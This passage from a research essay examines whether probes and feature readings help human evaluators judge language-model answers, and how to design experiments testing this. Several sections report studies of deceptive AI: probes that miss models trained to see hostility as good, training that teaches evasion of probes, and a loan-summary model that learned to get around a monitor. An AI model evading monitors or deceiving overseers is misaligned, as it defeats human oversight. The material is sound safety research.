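On average, a neuron stayed inactive on 36 per cent of the phrases that fitted its label (a precision of 0.64). For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Also, on average, half of the phrases that activated a neuron didn't fit its label (a recall of 0.50).

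Among these labels, a higher score from GPT-4 was no sign of a more accurate label. Huang and colleagues explain that the score came from only ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If a fraction *n* of all passages mention 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

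$$1 - (1-n)^5$$

If 1 passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, this chance is about 0.5 per cent. The label would almost always get a high score, even though it is wrong about one of its two years.

Features from sparse autoencoders seem to do better than these neurons. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages similar to those that activated a feature, then checked whether the new passages activated it too. Of 1,347 features that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 were active on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Differences between the new passages and the originals don't explain these failures, because people who compared a sample of the failed passages with the originals called 79 per cent indistinguishable, against 83 per cent for passages that had activated the feature.

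One cause is that a specific feature can take the place of a general one. A "mathematics" feature might stay inactive on an algebra problem because an "algebra" feature is active instead. An evaluator who finds a "harmful request" feature inactive could therefore approve a harmful request. The 82 unreliable features are only 6 per cent of the total, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded about four-fifths of the features they sampled, mostly because these were too rare or stopped responding when the passages were shortened. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger autoencoders.

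Researchers could publish an error rate beside each label to show evaluators how often the feature is active when it should be. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, in *Beyond Top Activations*, cut the cost of having people rate labels for vision networks by a factor of about 40, by choosing more informative images and combining the ratings more efficiently. But an error rate applies only to inputs like those in the test. Neuron 221 would have looked reliable in a test on Quora alone, and the outputs that most worry an evaluator may be unlike anything in the test set.

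### Readings that don't drive the answer

Even an accurate reading may describe something that played little part in the model's answer. A property is *decodable* if a probe can read it from the activations, and *causal* if changing it would change the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the two in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model. They told the model to answer incorrectly when asked if factual statements were true, and studied a probe for truth. To find which features the probe relied on, they calculated

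$$c_i = w \cdot d_i$$

Here *w* is the probe's direction and *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*. If *c*ᵢ is 3, each unit of that feature's activation adds 3 to the probe's score. The researchers also ranked the features by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

When the researchers removed 16 features that ranked highly on both lists, 13 per cent of the model's answers changed. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. The probe-only features had much more effect on the probe's own score, so an evaluator using that score would be relying partly on features whose removal usually didn't change the answer. Removing them still changed more answers than removing random features did, and the gap between the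 first two groups was smaller when the researchers repeated the test on other samples.

How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A probe that tracks truth could help someone judge an answer even if the model doesn't use what the probe reads. But on the helium question, a probe that detects the user's opinion wouldn't show that the opinion decided the answer.

The remedy is to intervene on the feature and see whether the answer changes. Huang and colleagues took prompts such as "The year after 2000 is" and replaced a labelled neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year. If the neuron encoded the year, the model's answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played the roles their labels described.

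Evaluators can also misread interventions. Tiwari and colleagues examined 800 statements and found that removing the features on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The model became more inclined to answer "False" but no more accurate. Someone who saw only that the answers had changed might have concluded that these features caused lying. An intervention that fails to change the output is also ambiguous, because other features may produce the same behavior. An evaluator who receives a finished report can't run an intervention herself, so she has to trust the person who did.

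### Wrong answers with clean readings

A deception probe is designed to detect signs that a model is saying something it represents as false, so it may detect nothing when the model represents a false answer as true. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 197 when asked for 14 × 14, which is 196. When asked whether its answer is right, the model gives "yes" a probability of 86 per cent.

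When a lie detector doesn't flag an answer, that answer may be only slightly more likely to be correct than it seemed before the check. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 10 are lies, 90 are sincere mistakes and the rest are correct. A perfect lie detector flags the 10 lies, but 90 of the remaining 990 answers are still wrong. The chance that an unflagged answer is wrong is therefore 9.1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent before the check. An evaluator who takes the absence of a flag as proof that an answer is correct will approve all 90 mistakes.

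She could use a probe for correctness instead. But the model, when asked, usually endorses the right answers in a probe's training data, so the probe may learn to detect endorsement. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the second is 2 if the model endorses the answer and −2 if it rejects it. Subtracting the average activation for wrong, rejected answers from the average for right, endorsed ones gives a probe direction of (2, 4).

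| Answer | Activation | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Right and endorsed | (1, 2) | 10 |
| Wrong but endorsed | (−1, 2) | 6 |
| Right but rejected | (1, −2) | −6 |
| Wrong and rejected | (−1, −2) | −10 |

This probe works whenever the model's assessment of itself is accurate. Otherwise, it ranks a wrong answer like 197 above a right answer that the model doubts. The problem is like that of separating "true" from "believed by smart people", except that the beliefs are the model's own.

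Lu found the same pattern in four models with up to 14 billion parameters. Probes for correctness often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. This happened in all eight tests where Lu trained a probe on every right and wrong answer in one subject and applied it to another. Lu chose questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and kept only the model's confident judgments about its answers. The results therefore don't show how often this problem would arise in ordinary use.

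Haralambiev (2026) similarly argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that if training leads a model to represent harmful behaviour as good, a probe that looks for inner conflict may find none. Haralambiev trained two small models to give the same hostile replies, one of them with reasoning that presented hostility as protecting the user. Probes caught the model trained without this reasoning almost every time but mostly missed the one trained with it. However, one of the probes also often flagged the original model, which wasn't hostile, so the experiment is only weak support for the argument. Earlier work that Haralambiev cites also found that training a model against a probe can teach the model to evade it, which makes the probe less reliable.

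Researchers could make this mistake less likely by publishing a probe's error rate on confident wrong answers separately from its overall error rate. Evaluators would then know how little a clean reading does to rule out a confident wrong answer. But to measure that rate, researchers need questions whose answers they can check.

### Explanations with nothing in them

Evaluators can also respond to the mere presence of an explanation. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library's copying machine to let her go first. When the request was small, 60 per cent agreed if she gave no reason, 94 per cent if she said she was in a rush, and 93 per cent if she said only that she had to make copies, which told them nothing new.

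*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this also happens with software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanation, ten saw a real one, and ten saw an empty one (for example, that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm"). Nobody in the first group chose the salad, but four of the ten people in each of the other groups did. People also trusted the app about as much with empty explanations as with real ones.

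With ten people in a group, a difference as large as 0 versus 4 would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time. Choosing the salad also wasn't clearly a mistake, since the mother was willing to eat it if the alternatives were much worse for her diet. So the study is more useful as a warning than as a measurement. An evaluator might react the same way to a graph she can't interpret, or to one of the heatmaps that barely change when researchers randomise the network's weights.

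*Sham evidence*, such as a list of features from an unrelated prompt, can reveal this problem because it looks like a real internal reading but carries no information. If shams influence an evaluator's verdicts as much as real readings do, the content of the real readings probably isn't what persuades her. But this test reveals only a general tendency, not which real readings she misunderstood. If the shams are obviously odd, she may also spot them and still be misled by a subtler error.

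Evidence that looks odd can lead to the opposite mistake. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. An evaluator could likewise reject a sound model because it relies on concepts she finds strange.

### Practitioners who explain away a fault

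Technical training doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use popular explanation tools to examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had hidden several problems in the data. For instance, they changed the recorded age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at that age.

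The charts clearly showed the jump at age 38, but only 4 of the 11 participants expressed any doubt about it. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant didn't know why being 38 should matter but accepted it because "the explanation clearly shows it", treating the sign of a fault as a reason to trust the model. Others assumed the tools must be sound because they were public and widely used.

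Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them misleading charts, with the names rearranged so that the least important facts appeared to be the most important. People who saw these charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did and were no more likely to voice suspicions. Many relied on their general experience with such models instead of examining the charts. An evaluator could similarly doubt a reading and approve the model anyway.

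Experience may help somewhat, since Kaur and colleagues saw less of this bias towards approval among more experienced data scientists. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, studied 23 data scientists and found that novices used such tools out of curiosity, while experts were more concerned with efficiency and caution. Understanding the display may matter too. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports that people who better understood visualisations of biased models trusted those models less.

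People also draw conclusions that an explanation can't support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about a model that decided whether to raise someone's credit limit. One chart showed how the decision would change if a single fact about the applicant changed. Some participants used the shape of the curve to judge how important that fact was overall, which the chart didn't show. Seeing additional explanations didn't reliably correct them. They tended to treat agreement between explanations as confirmation and to dismiss conflicts.

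Xuan and colleagues had more success with a chatbot that told people what a chart could not show, then offered a different chart that answered their question. In a study with 316 people, the chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions. This approach works when the designers know an explanation's limits. A natural-language autoencoder's description may contain invented details, and nobody can yet provide the same guidance for each of its sentences.

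Showing the readings to a second person who hasn't heard the first one's theory can also help limit confirmation bias. Suppose an evaluator who suspects sycophancy sees the label "positive response to the user" and takes it as proof. A colleague without that suspicion might point out that the feature could reflect ordinary politeness. But a second reader won't catch a mistake that anyone would make from the same misleading passages. Both of Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in 27 of the 33 sets from random directions.

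### Misreadings that nobody corrects

An evaluator who uses internal evidence because she can't check the output usually doesn't find out when she has misread that evidence, so she can't learn from the mistake. People often get better at judging unfamiliar evidence by finding out when they were wrong. A radiologist who misreads a scan may later see the biopsy result, and after enough cases she can learn which signs mislead her. But an evaluator who approves a wrong answer because she misunderstood a probe may never discover the error.

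In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked 107 people online to study a model that predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Participants saw how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the prediction. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7, and again after each of several tasks.

| When participants rated themselves | Average rating of their understanding |
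|---|---|
| After seeing predictions alone | 4.33 |
| After seeing explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 4.61 |
| After taking a test on its predictions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

Participants answered 2.66 of the eight test questions correctly on average, compared with 1.86 for guessing, so they had learned something from the explanations. But taking the test didn't make them realise how little they understood, and their ratings fell significantly only when they saw their results. In another version of the study, a moderator supervised 40 people, and their average rating dropped from 4.60 to 3.95 after they wrote down how the model worked. An evaluator might therefore become less overconfident by explaining her reasoning to someone else, but doing so can't show her which of her conclusions are wrong.

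An evaluator who can't find out which answers were correct may instead treat a probe's agreement with her as evidence that both are right. If the probe keeps flagging answers she already doubted, she will probably come to trust both it and herself more. But suppose that she and the probe both respond to hesitant wording, and that judging answers by their wording gives the right verdict 60 per cent of the time. They could agree on every answer and still be wrong about 40 in every 100, and each agreement would increase her confidence but not her accuracy.

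The best available remedy is to give the evaluator regular practice on cases where somebody else knows the truth, and to show her the results. She would need many cases, because if she judged 14 of 20 correctly, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent. The cases would also have to be ones that people can check, or come from models with planted faults. She could learn from them that she trusts feature labels too readily, but they might not prepare her for a model's sincere mistake on a question too hard for the people who set the practice.

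## How can an experiment show that internal evidence helps?

Evaluators can practise using internal evidence, and experiments can test whether it helps them, only if somebody else knows the right verdicts. But the evidence is meant for outputs that nobody can check. One way around this is to recruit evaluators who know less about the task than other available people.

### Non-experts judge and experts keep score

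*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) calls this arrangement *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. The less capable group tries to reach the judgments that the more capable group would make, using whatever help the researchers want to test. For example, people who can't program might supervise a coding model, and software engineers would then check how well they did. The experts take no part until the end, so the non-experts are in much the same position as people overseeing a model more capable than anyone. A commenter on Cotra's proposal suggested that researchers could also create non-experts by giving capable people too little time or withholding some of the facts.

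Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chat assistant that often made mistakes. One set of questions came from school, university and professional exams, and the other covered stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. The datasets already contained the correct answers, so no experts took part.

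| Who answered | Exam questions correct (%) | Timed reading questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, using the best method tried | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

These are large gains, but only four people contributed to each column. Bowman and colleagues recruited five for each task and left out the best one, who outperformed the model without its help. They also told participants the correct answer after every question, which nobody could do for a real overseer. Participants could question the model but not see its internals. The same design could test internal evidence if some participants also saw readings from the model's internals.

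### Predicting what a model will do

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three ways to evaluate an explanation. In *application-grounded* evaluation, its intended users do their real job with it. For example, a safety team might use it to decide whether to release a model. *Human-grounded* evaluation uses simpler tasks and usually laypeople. *Functionally grounded* evaluation uses a formal measure instead of people, such as how well an explanation predicts a feature's activity. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this third method most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of explanation being measured. Most figures for probes and feature explanations are functionally grounded, and few are backed by such experiments.

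A common human-grounded task tests *simulatability*, which is how well a person can predict a model's behaviour. In *forward simulation*, the person predicts the model's output on a new input. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts what the model will do with a changed version of that input. Karvonen and colleagues' test with edited prompts used counterfactual simulation, with AI agents making the predictions.

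Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of test with 32 undergraduates and two small models, one that classified film reviews and one that predicted people's incomes. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a model's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted its output again. The test cases came without explanations because many explanations give away the model's output. Half of the model's predictions were wrong, so students couldn't succeed just by working out the right answer.

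The researchers tested five types of explanation and made 20 overlapping comparisons, two of which were statistically significant. LIME, which lists the facts that most influenced a prediction, improved students' accuracy on the income model by 11 points. Showing a similar known case improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20, so both results need to be replicated. Students' ratings of an explanation didn't predict whether they would answer correctly with it.

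Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between the two rounds to the explanations. But the students also saw the examples a second time, which might have helped by itself. A separate group that studied the examples twice without explanations would have shown whether it did.

Simulation is a reasonable test for someone deciding whether to accept a model, because she needs to know how it will behave in other cases. It is a poor test of whether people can judge an answer, because an evaluator might correctly predict that a model will answer B to the helium question without knowing whether B is right. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) notes that few studies have measured whether explanations help people predict the correct answer instead of the model's output.

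### Four groups of evaluators

An experiment on judging answers needs four groups, with evaluators assigned to them at random. Everyone sees the same outputs, including any written reasoning.

| Group | What evaluators see besides the output | What it means if the group with real evidence does better |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | Nothing | The evidence, or something that came with it, improved verdicts |
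| Sham evidence | Readings that belong to other outputs | The content of the readings mattered, and not just the presence of a display |
| Equally costly help | Help that doesn't use the model's internals | Looking inside the model was worth more than another use of the same time and money |
| Real internal evidence | Readings that belong to the output | |

The output-only group is the baseline for uplift, but people with a display might beat it just because they spend longer on each answer, or because the display makes them suspect an error and take more care. Sham evidence should have the same effects. Researchers can make it by shuffling the real readings among the outputs. In the first section's example, a probe flagged 24 of 100 answers, including 16 of the 20 wrong ones. After shuffling, there would still be 24 flags, but on average only about 5 would fall on wrong answers.

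Feature lists are harder to fake, because an evaluator judging a chemistry answer will notice a feature about football. Researchers could swap lists only between questions on the same subject, then ask evaluators whether they thought the lists were genuine. If most of the sham group recognized the lists as fake and ignored them, they were judging from the outputs alone, just like the output-only group.

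A group given sham evidence can't replace the output-only group, because sham evidence may make people's judgments less accurate. Suppose evaluators are right 65 per cent of the time with the output alone, 65 per cent with real evidence and 58 per cent with sham evidence. Accuracy is 7 points higher with real evidence than with sham evidence, but no higher than with the output alone.

The hardest group to beat is the one given other help that takes as much time or money. If reading a feature list takes three minutes, its members could spend that time on a critique by a second model that has read only the text, along with a confidence score based on output probabilities. For an attribution graph that takes an hour to read, the fair alternative might be part of an hour with a specialist. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing explanations with ones written by people, which would be another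 demanding test.

### Verdicts that don't come from the tool

The correct verdicts have to come from a source other than the readings being tested. Otherwise, evaluators can score well just by copying the display, as they could in the trial with 246 chatbot users.

Planting errors solves this problem because the researchers know where they put them. Lim and colleagues checked by hand that each solution they had altered contained exactly one error. Altering the text works for a study of written reasoning, but not for one of internal evidence, because the model never made those mistakes. Its activations come from writing the correct version. Running the edited text back through the model would show how it processes someone else's error, which may differ considerably from how it produces its own.

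Researchers can cause a model to make errors by training it to make them or by putting a misleading hint in the prompt. But narrow training may leave unusually clear traces, as in the auditing games. Natural errors are more realistic, but experts have to find them, and enough experts have to agree that they are errors. These experts must not see the internal readings, which could influence the verdicts that the readings are tested against.

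### Why deception is hard to label

Many people want internal evidence mainly to catch deception, for which correct verdicts are especially hard to obtain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. They focus on *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome.

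It is hard to tell whether a model is acting strategically, based on what it expects a monitor to conclude, or repeating behaviour that has worked before. Smith and colleagues describe a model that summarised loan applications and learned to favour some nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model began describing applicants from the other countries more critically. The summaries alone don't show whether it was planning to fool the monitor or had just acquired a habit of writing that way.

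Role-play causes a different problem, because it can be unclear whether a model that says something false in character is being deceptive. In one test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would probably send prompts like these, it often suggested an AI safety researcher. The model may have been acting, and an actor who says false lines on stage isn't trying to deceive the audience.

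A prompt can also change what a model represents as true. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Labelling "I am Qwen" as a lie would assume that the model still represented itself as Gemini.

None of the workarounds that Smith and colleagues consider fully solves the problem. Labelling only cases where the model writes down its intention to deceive would be reliable for now, but an evaluator could catch those cases from the text alone. Researchers can try to train a false belief into a model, but the model may not come to hold it, and they would have to check with much the same methods they use on any other model. Cases from ordinary use are less artificial, but the model's behaviour in them has more possible explanations.

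For a first experiment, it makes sense to ask evaluators whether an answer is wrong rather than whether the model is deceiving anyone, because researchers can then be confident about which verdicts are correct. Internal evidence that helps evaluators spot wrong answers might still not help them detect deception.

### More suspicious or more discerning

An evaluator who rejects more wrong outputs may only have become more suspicious in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two possibilities. Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that she rejects and *F* the share of right outputs that she rejects. Her *sensitivity*, *d′*, and her *response bias*, *c*, are

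$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

*z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.6) is about 0.25 and *z*(0.2) is about −0.84. A *d′* of 0 means that she can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. A positive *c* means that she leans towards accepting outputs, and a negative *c* means that she leans towards rejecting them.

Suppose internal evidence makes an evaluator reject more outputs of both kinds, as in this invented example.

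| Measure | Output only | With internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (%) | 60 | 77 |
| Right outputs rejected (%) | 20 | 37 |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Response bias, *c* | 0.29 | −0.20 |
| Accuracy if 80% of outputs are wrong (%) | 64 | 74 |
| Accuracy if 50% of outputs are wrong (%) | 70 | 70 |
| Accuracy if 10% of outputs are wrong (%) | 78 | 64 |

The evidence hasn't made her any better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. But her accuracy would rise by 10 points on a test made up mostly of wrong outputs, and it would fall by 14 points if she then used the evidence on a model that is usually right. An auditing game in which every model has a fault is an extreme case of such a test.

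The gap between the two rejection rates, recommended in an earlier section, is 40 points in both columns, so it leads to the same conclusion here. It is less reliable when the bias is extreme. If the evaluator rejected 97 per cent of wrong outputs and 80 per cent of right ones, the gap would shrink to 17 points, but *d′* would hardly change. However, *d′* assumes that her suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong outputs, so researchers should also report both rejection rates.

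It also helps to ask evaluators what they think is wrong. Lim and colleagues had participants pick the faulty step and then choose the type of error from five options, three of which were never correct. Someone with only a vague suspicion would have trouble getting both right.

*Calibration* measures whether people's confidence matches their accuracy. Bowman and colleagues grouped answers into *K* levels of confidence and averaged the differences:

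$$\text{calibration error} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\,\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\,\big|$$

Calibration error measures how far people's confidence is from their accuracy. If they are right on only 70 per cent of the verdicts they give with 90 per cent confidence, that confidence level contributes a gap of 20 points. On the timed reading questions, the assistant reduced people's calibration error from 17 to 7. On the exam questions, it made them more accurate but raised their calibration error from 6 to 12, because their average confidence rose even more, from 54 to 80 per cent. People who become more accurate can therefore become worse at recognising which of their verdicts need a second opinion.

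Researchers should also record how long each judgment takes. An evaluator who spends three minutes on each answer and is right 70 per cent of the time gives 14 correct verdicts and 6 wrong ones in an hour. If internal evidence slows her to five minutes but makes her right 80 per cent of the time, she gives about 10 correct verdicts and 2 wrong ones. Someone with a long backlog might prefer the faster method, but someone approving drug doses should prefer the more accurate one.

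### How many people an experiment needs

Small experiments can easily miss a useful gain. Suppose evaluators are right 60 per cent of the time with the output alone and 70 per cent with internal evidence. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 356$$

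judgments, where *p*₁ is 0.6, *p*₂ is 0.7 and *p̄* is their average.

This formula treats every judgment as independent, but judgments by the same person tend to resemble each other because some people are better at the task. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. If each person makes *m* judgments, the number of judgments has to rise by a factor of

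$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 20 judgments each and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Each group then needs about 1,032 judgments, or 52 people.

| Judgments per person | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 356 |
| 5 | 100 |
| 20 | 52 |
| 100 | 39 |

Asking each person for more judgments soon stops helping. With this correlation, each group needs at least 36 people, no matter how many judgments each person makes.

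An experiment's result may depend on which answers people judge, as well as on who judges them. If everyone judges the same 20 answers, recruiting more people won't make the result less dependent on those answers. Hase and Bansal accounted for both kinds of variation by resampling students and test items when they estimated their uncertainty. Using several hundred answers, and showing each evaluator a random selection, reduces the influence of any one answer.

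The comparison with help that takes equal resources needs the largest sample, because the difference is likely to be smaller. If people reach 65 per cent accuracy with that help and 70 per cent with internal evidence, each group needs about 1,377 independent judgments. One person's judgments are not fully independent of each other, so at 20 judgments each, this requires 200 people per group. An experiment with 52 people per group would probably find no significant difference, which might be mistaken for evidence that the two kinds of help are equally good.

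### Training, expertise and auditors who can play only once

Every group should get the same amount of training. If only the people with internal evidence get an hour of instruction, they may do better because they practised judging answers. The training should include feedback on separate questions, so people can learn how often a reading is wrong, but the feedback should stop when the test begins. Researchers should also test people again later, because the quotes that at first helped the raters in Jain and colleagues' study no longer helped once the raters had practised.

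Removing participants can make a comparison unfair. Hase and Bansal screened out two students who didn't understand the explanations or the procedure. That makes sense for testing an explanation at its best. But if a display is hard to understand and researchers remove everyone who fails a quiz on it, the people left in that group may be more capable than those in the other groups. It is safer to screen for general ability before assigning people to groups, then keep everyone who was assigned in the main analysis.

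How much internal evidence helps may depend on the reader's expertise. A chemist may gain nothing from a probe on chemistry answers because she can already judge them, while someone who knows no chemistry may gain a lot. Experience with interpretability tools is a separate kind of expertise, so a trial with ordinary users can't show how much an attribution graph would help trained readers. Researchers could recruit people with and without each kind and report the results separately.

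Audits of whole models are harder to test because each auditor can search for a given fault only once. The game with four teams was far too small to compare tools. Even if a tool doubled the share of faulty models that auditors correctly reject, from 30 to 60 per cent, researchers would need 42 audits of faulty models per group to detect the improvement. They also need sound models to count false alarms. If half the models are sound and each auditor examines one model, each group needs 84 auditors.

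Giving each auditor four models, two faulty and two sound, would reduce the number needed to about 24 auditors per group if ρ is again 0.1. The faults would have to be different enough that finding one doesn't reveal the other. Having the same auditors switch between tools would reduce the number further, but skills learned with one tool carry over to the next. For example, an auditor who has seen a feature expose a model that exploits its judges may think to ask the next model about judges, even without the features.

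AI agents could reduce the cost because they can repeat the same audit. Researchers can sensibly use them to choose which tools to test with people, and they are the right subjects if agents will do the auditing in practice. Before using agents as stand-ins for people, researchers would have to test both on the same cases with several tools and check that the tools that help agents also help people. A hundred attempts by one agent are also more like a hundred judgments from one person than one judgment from each of a hundred people. In CHIVE, the same readings made one agent's predictions much worse but barely changed those of two others.

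### A protocol for confident wrong answers

A good first experiment would use answers that a model gives consistently, because asking the model again won't expose mistakes in them. Wang's financial questions produced many such mistakes. The following protocol uses advanced chemistry questions and evaluators who have not studied chemistry beyond school.

1. **Collect the answers.** Researchers put several thousand questions to an open model, nine times each, and keep the questions on which all nine answers agree. Two chemists independently work out the correct answers without seeing any internal readings. The researchers then choose 200 right and 200 wrong answers, matched for topic, length and the probability the model gives when asked whether its answer is correct.
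2. **Confirm that output inspection fails.** Thirty non-chemists judge 20 answers each with only the model's answer and written reasoning. The experiment goes ahead if they are right no more than about 60 per cent of the time and chemists judging the same material are right at least 90 per cent of the time.
3. **Prepare the evidence.** Researchers train a probe for correctness on other questions and measure its error rates on a further set. If the probe barely separates right from wrong there, they stop, because no evaluator could gain much from it. Otherwise, they fix the display, which shows the reading and these error rates.
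4. **Assign the groups.** After a general screening test, 504 new evaluators join the groups at random. The groups with real evidence and equally costly help have 200 people each, because the difference between them may be small. The output-only and sham groups have 52 each. The equally costly help is a critique by a second model that has read only the text.
5. **Train everyone.** Each person gets an hour of instruction and practice with feedback on separate questions. The sham group practises with real readings, because shuffled ones would teach its members to ignore the display.
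6. **Collect the verdicts.** Each evaluator judges 20 answers chosen at random from the 400, with the same time limit and no feedback. Everyone knows that about half of the 400 are wrong. For each answer, evaluators accept or reject it, say how confident they are and mark the step they doubt most.
7. **Compare the groups.** Before collecting any verdicts, the researchers publish their main test, which is whether *d′* is higher with real evidence than in each of the other three groups. With no bias either way, 60 per cent accuracy corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.5 and 70 per cent to about 1.05. They also report both rejection rates, calibration and time.
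8. **Repeat the test.** The same people return a month later, after more practice, and judge new answers from a reserve set collected in the same way.

Researchers should also compare the evaluators' accuracy with that of a program that rejects every answer whose probe reading passes a threshold chosen in advance. They can calculate the program's accuracy without participants. Suppose evaluators are right 60 per cent of the time with the output alone and 70 per cent with the probe, while the program is right 74 per cent of the time. The probe has then helped the evaluators, but on these questions the program alone is more accurate than evaluators who use the probe.
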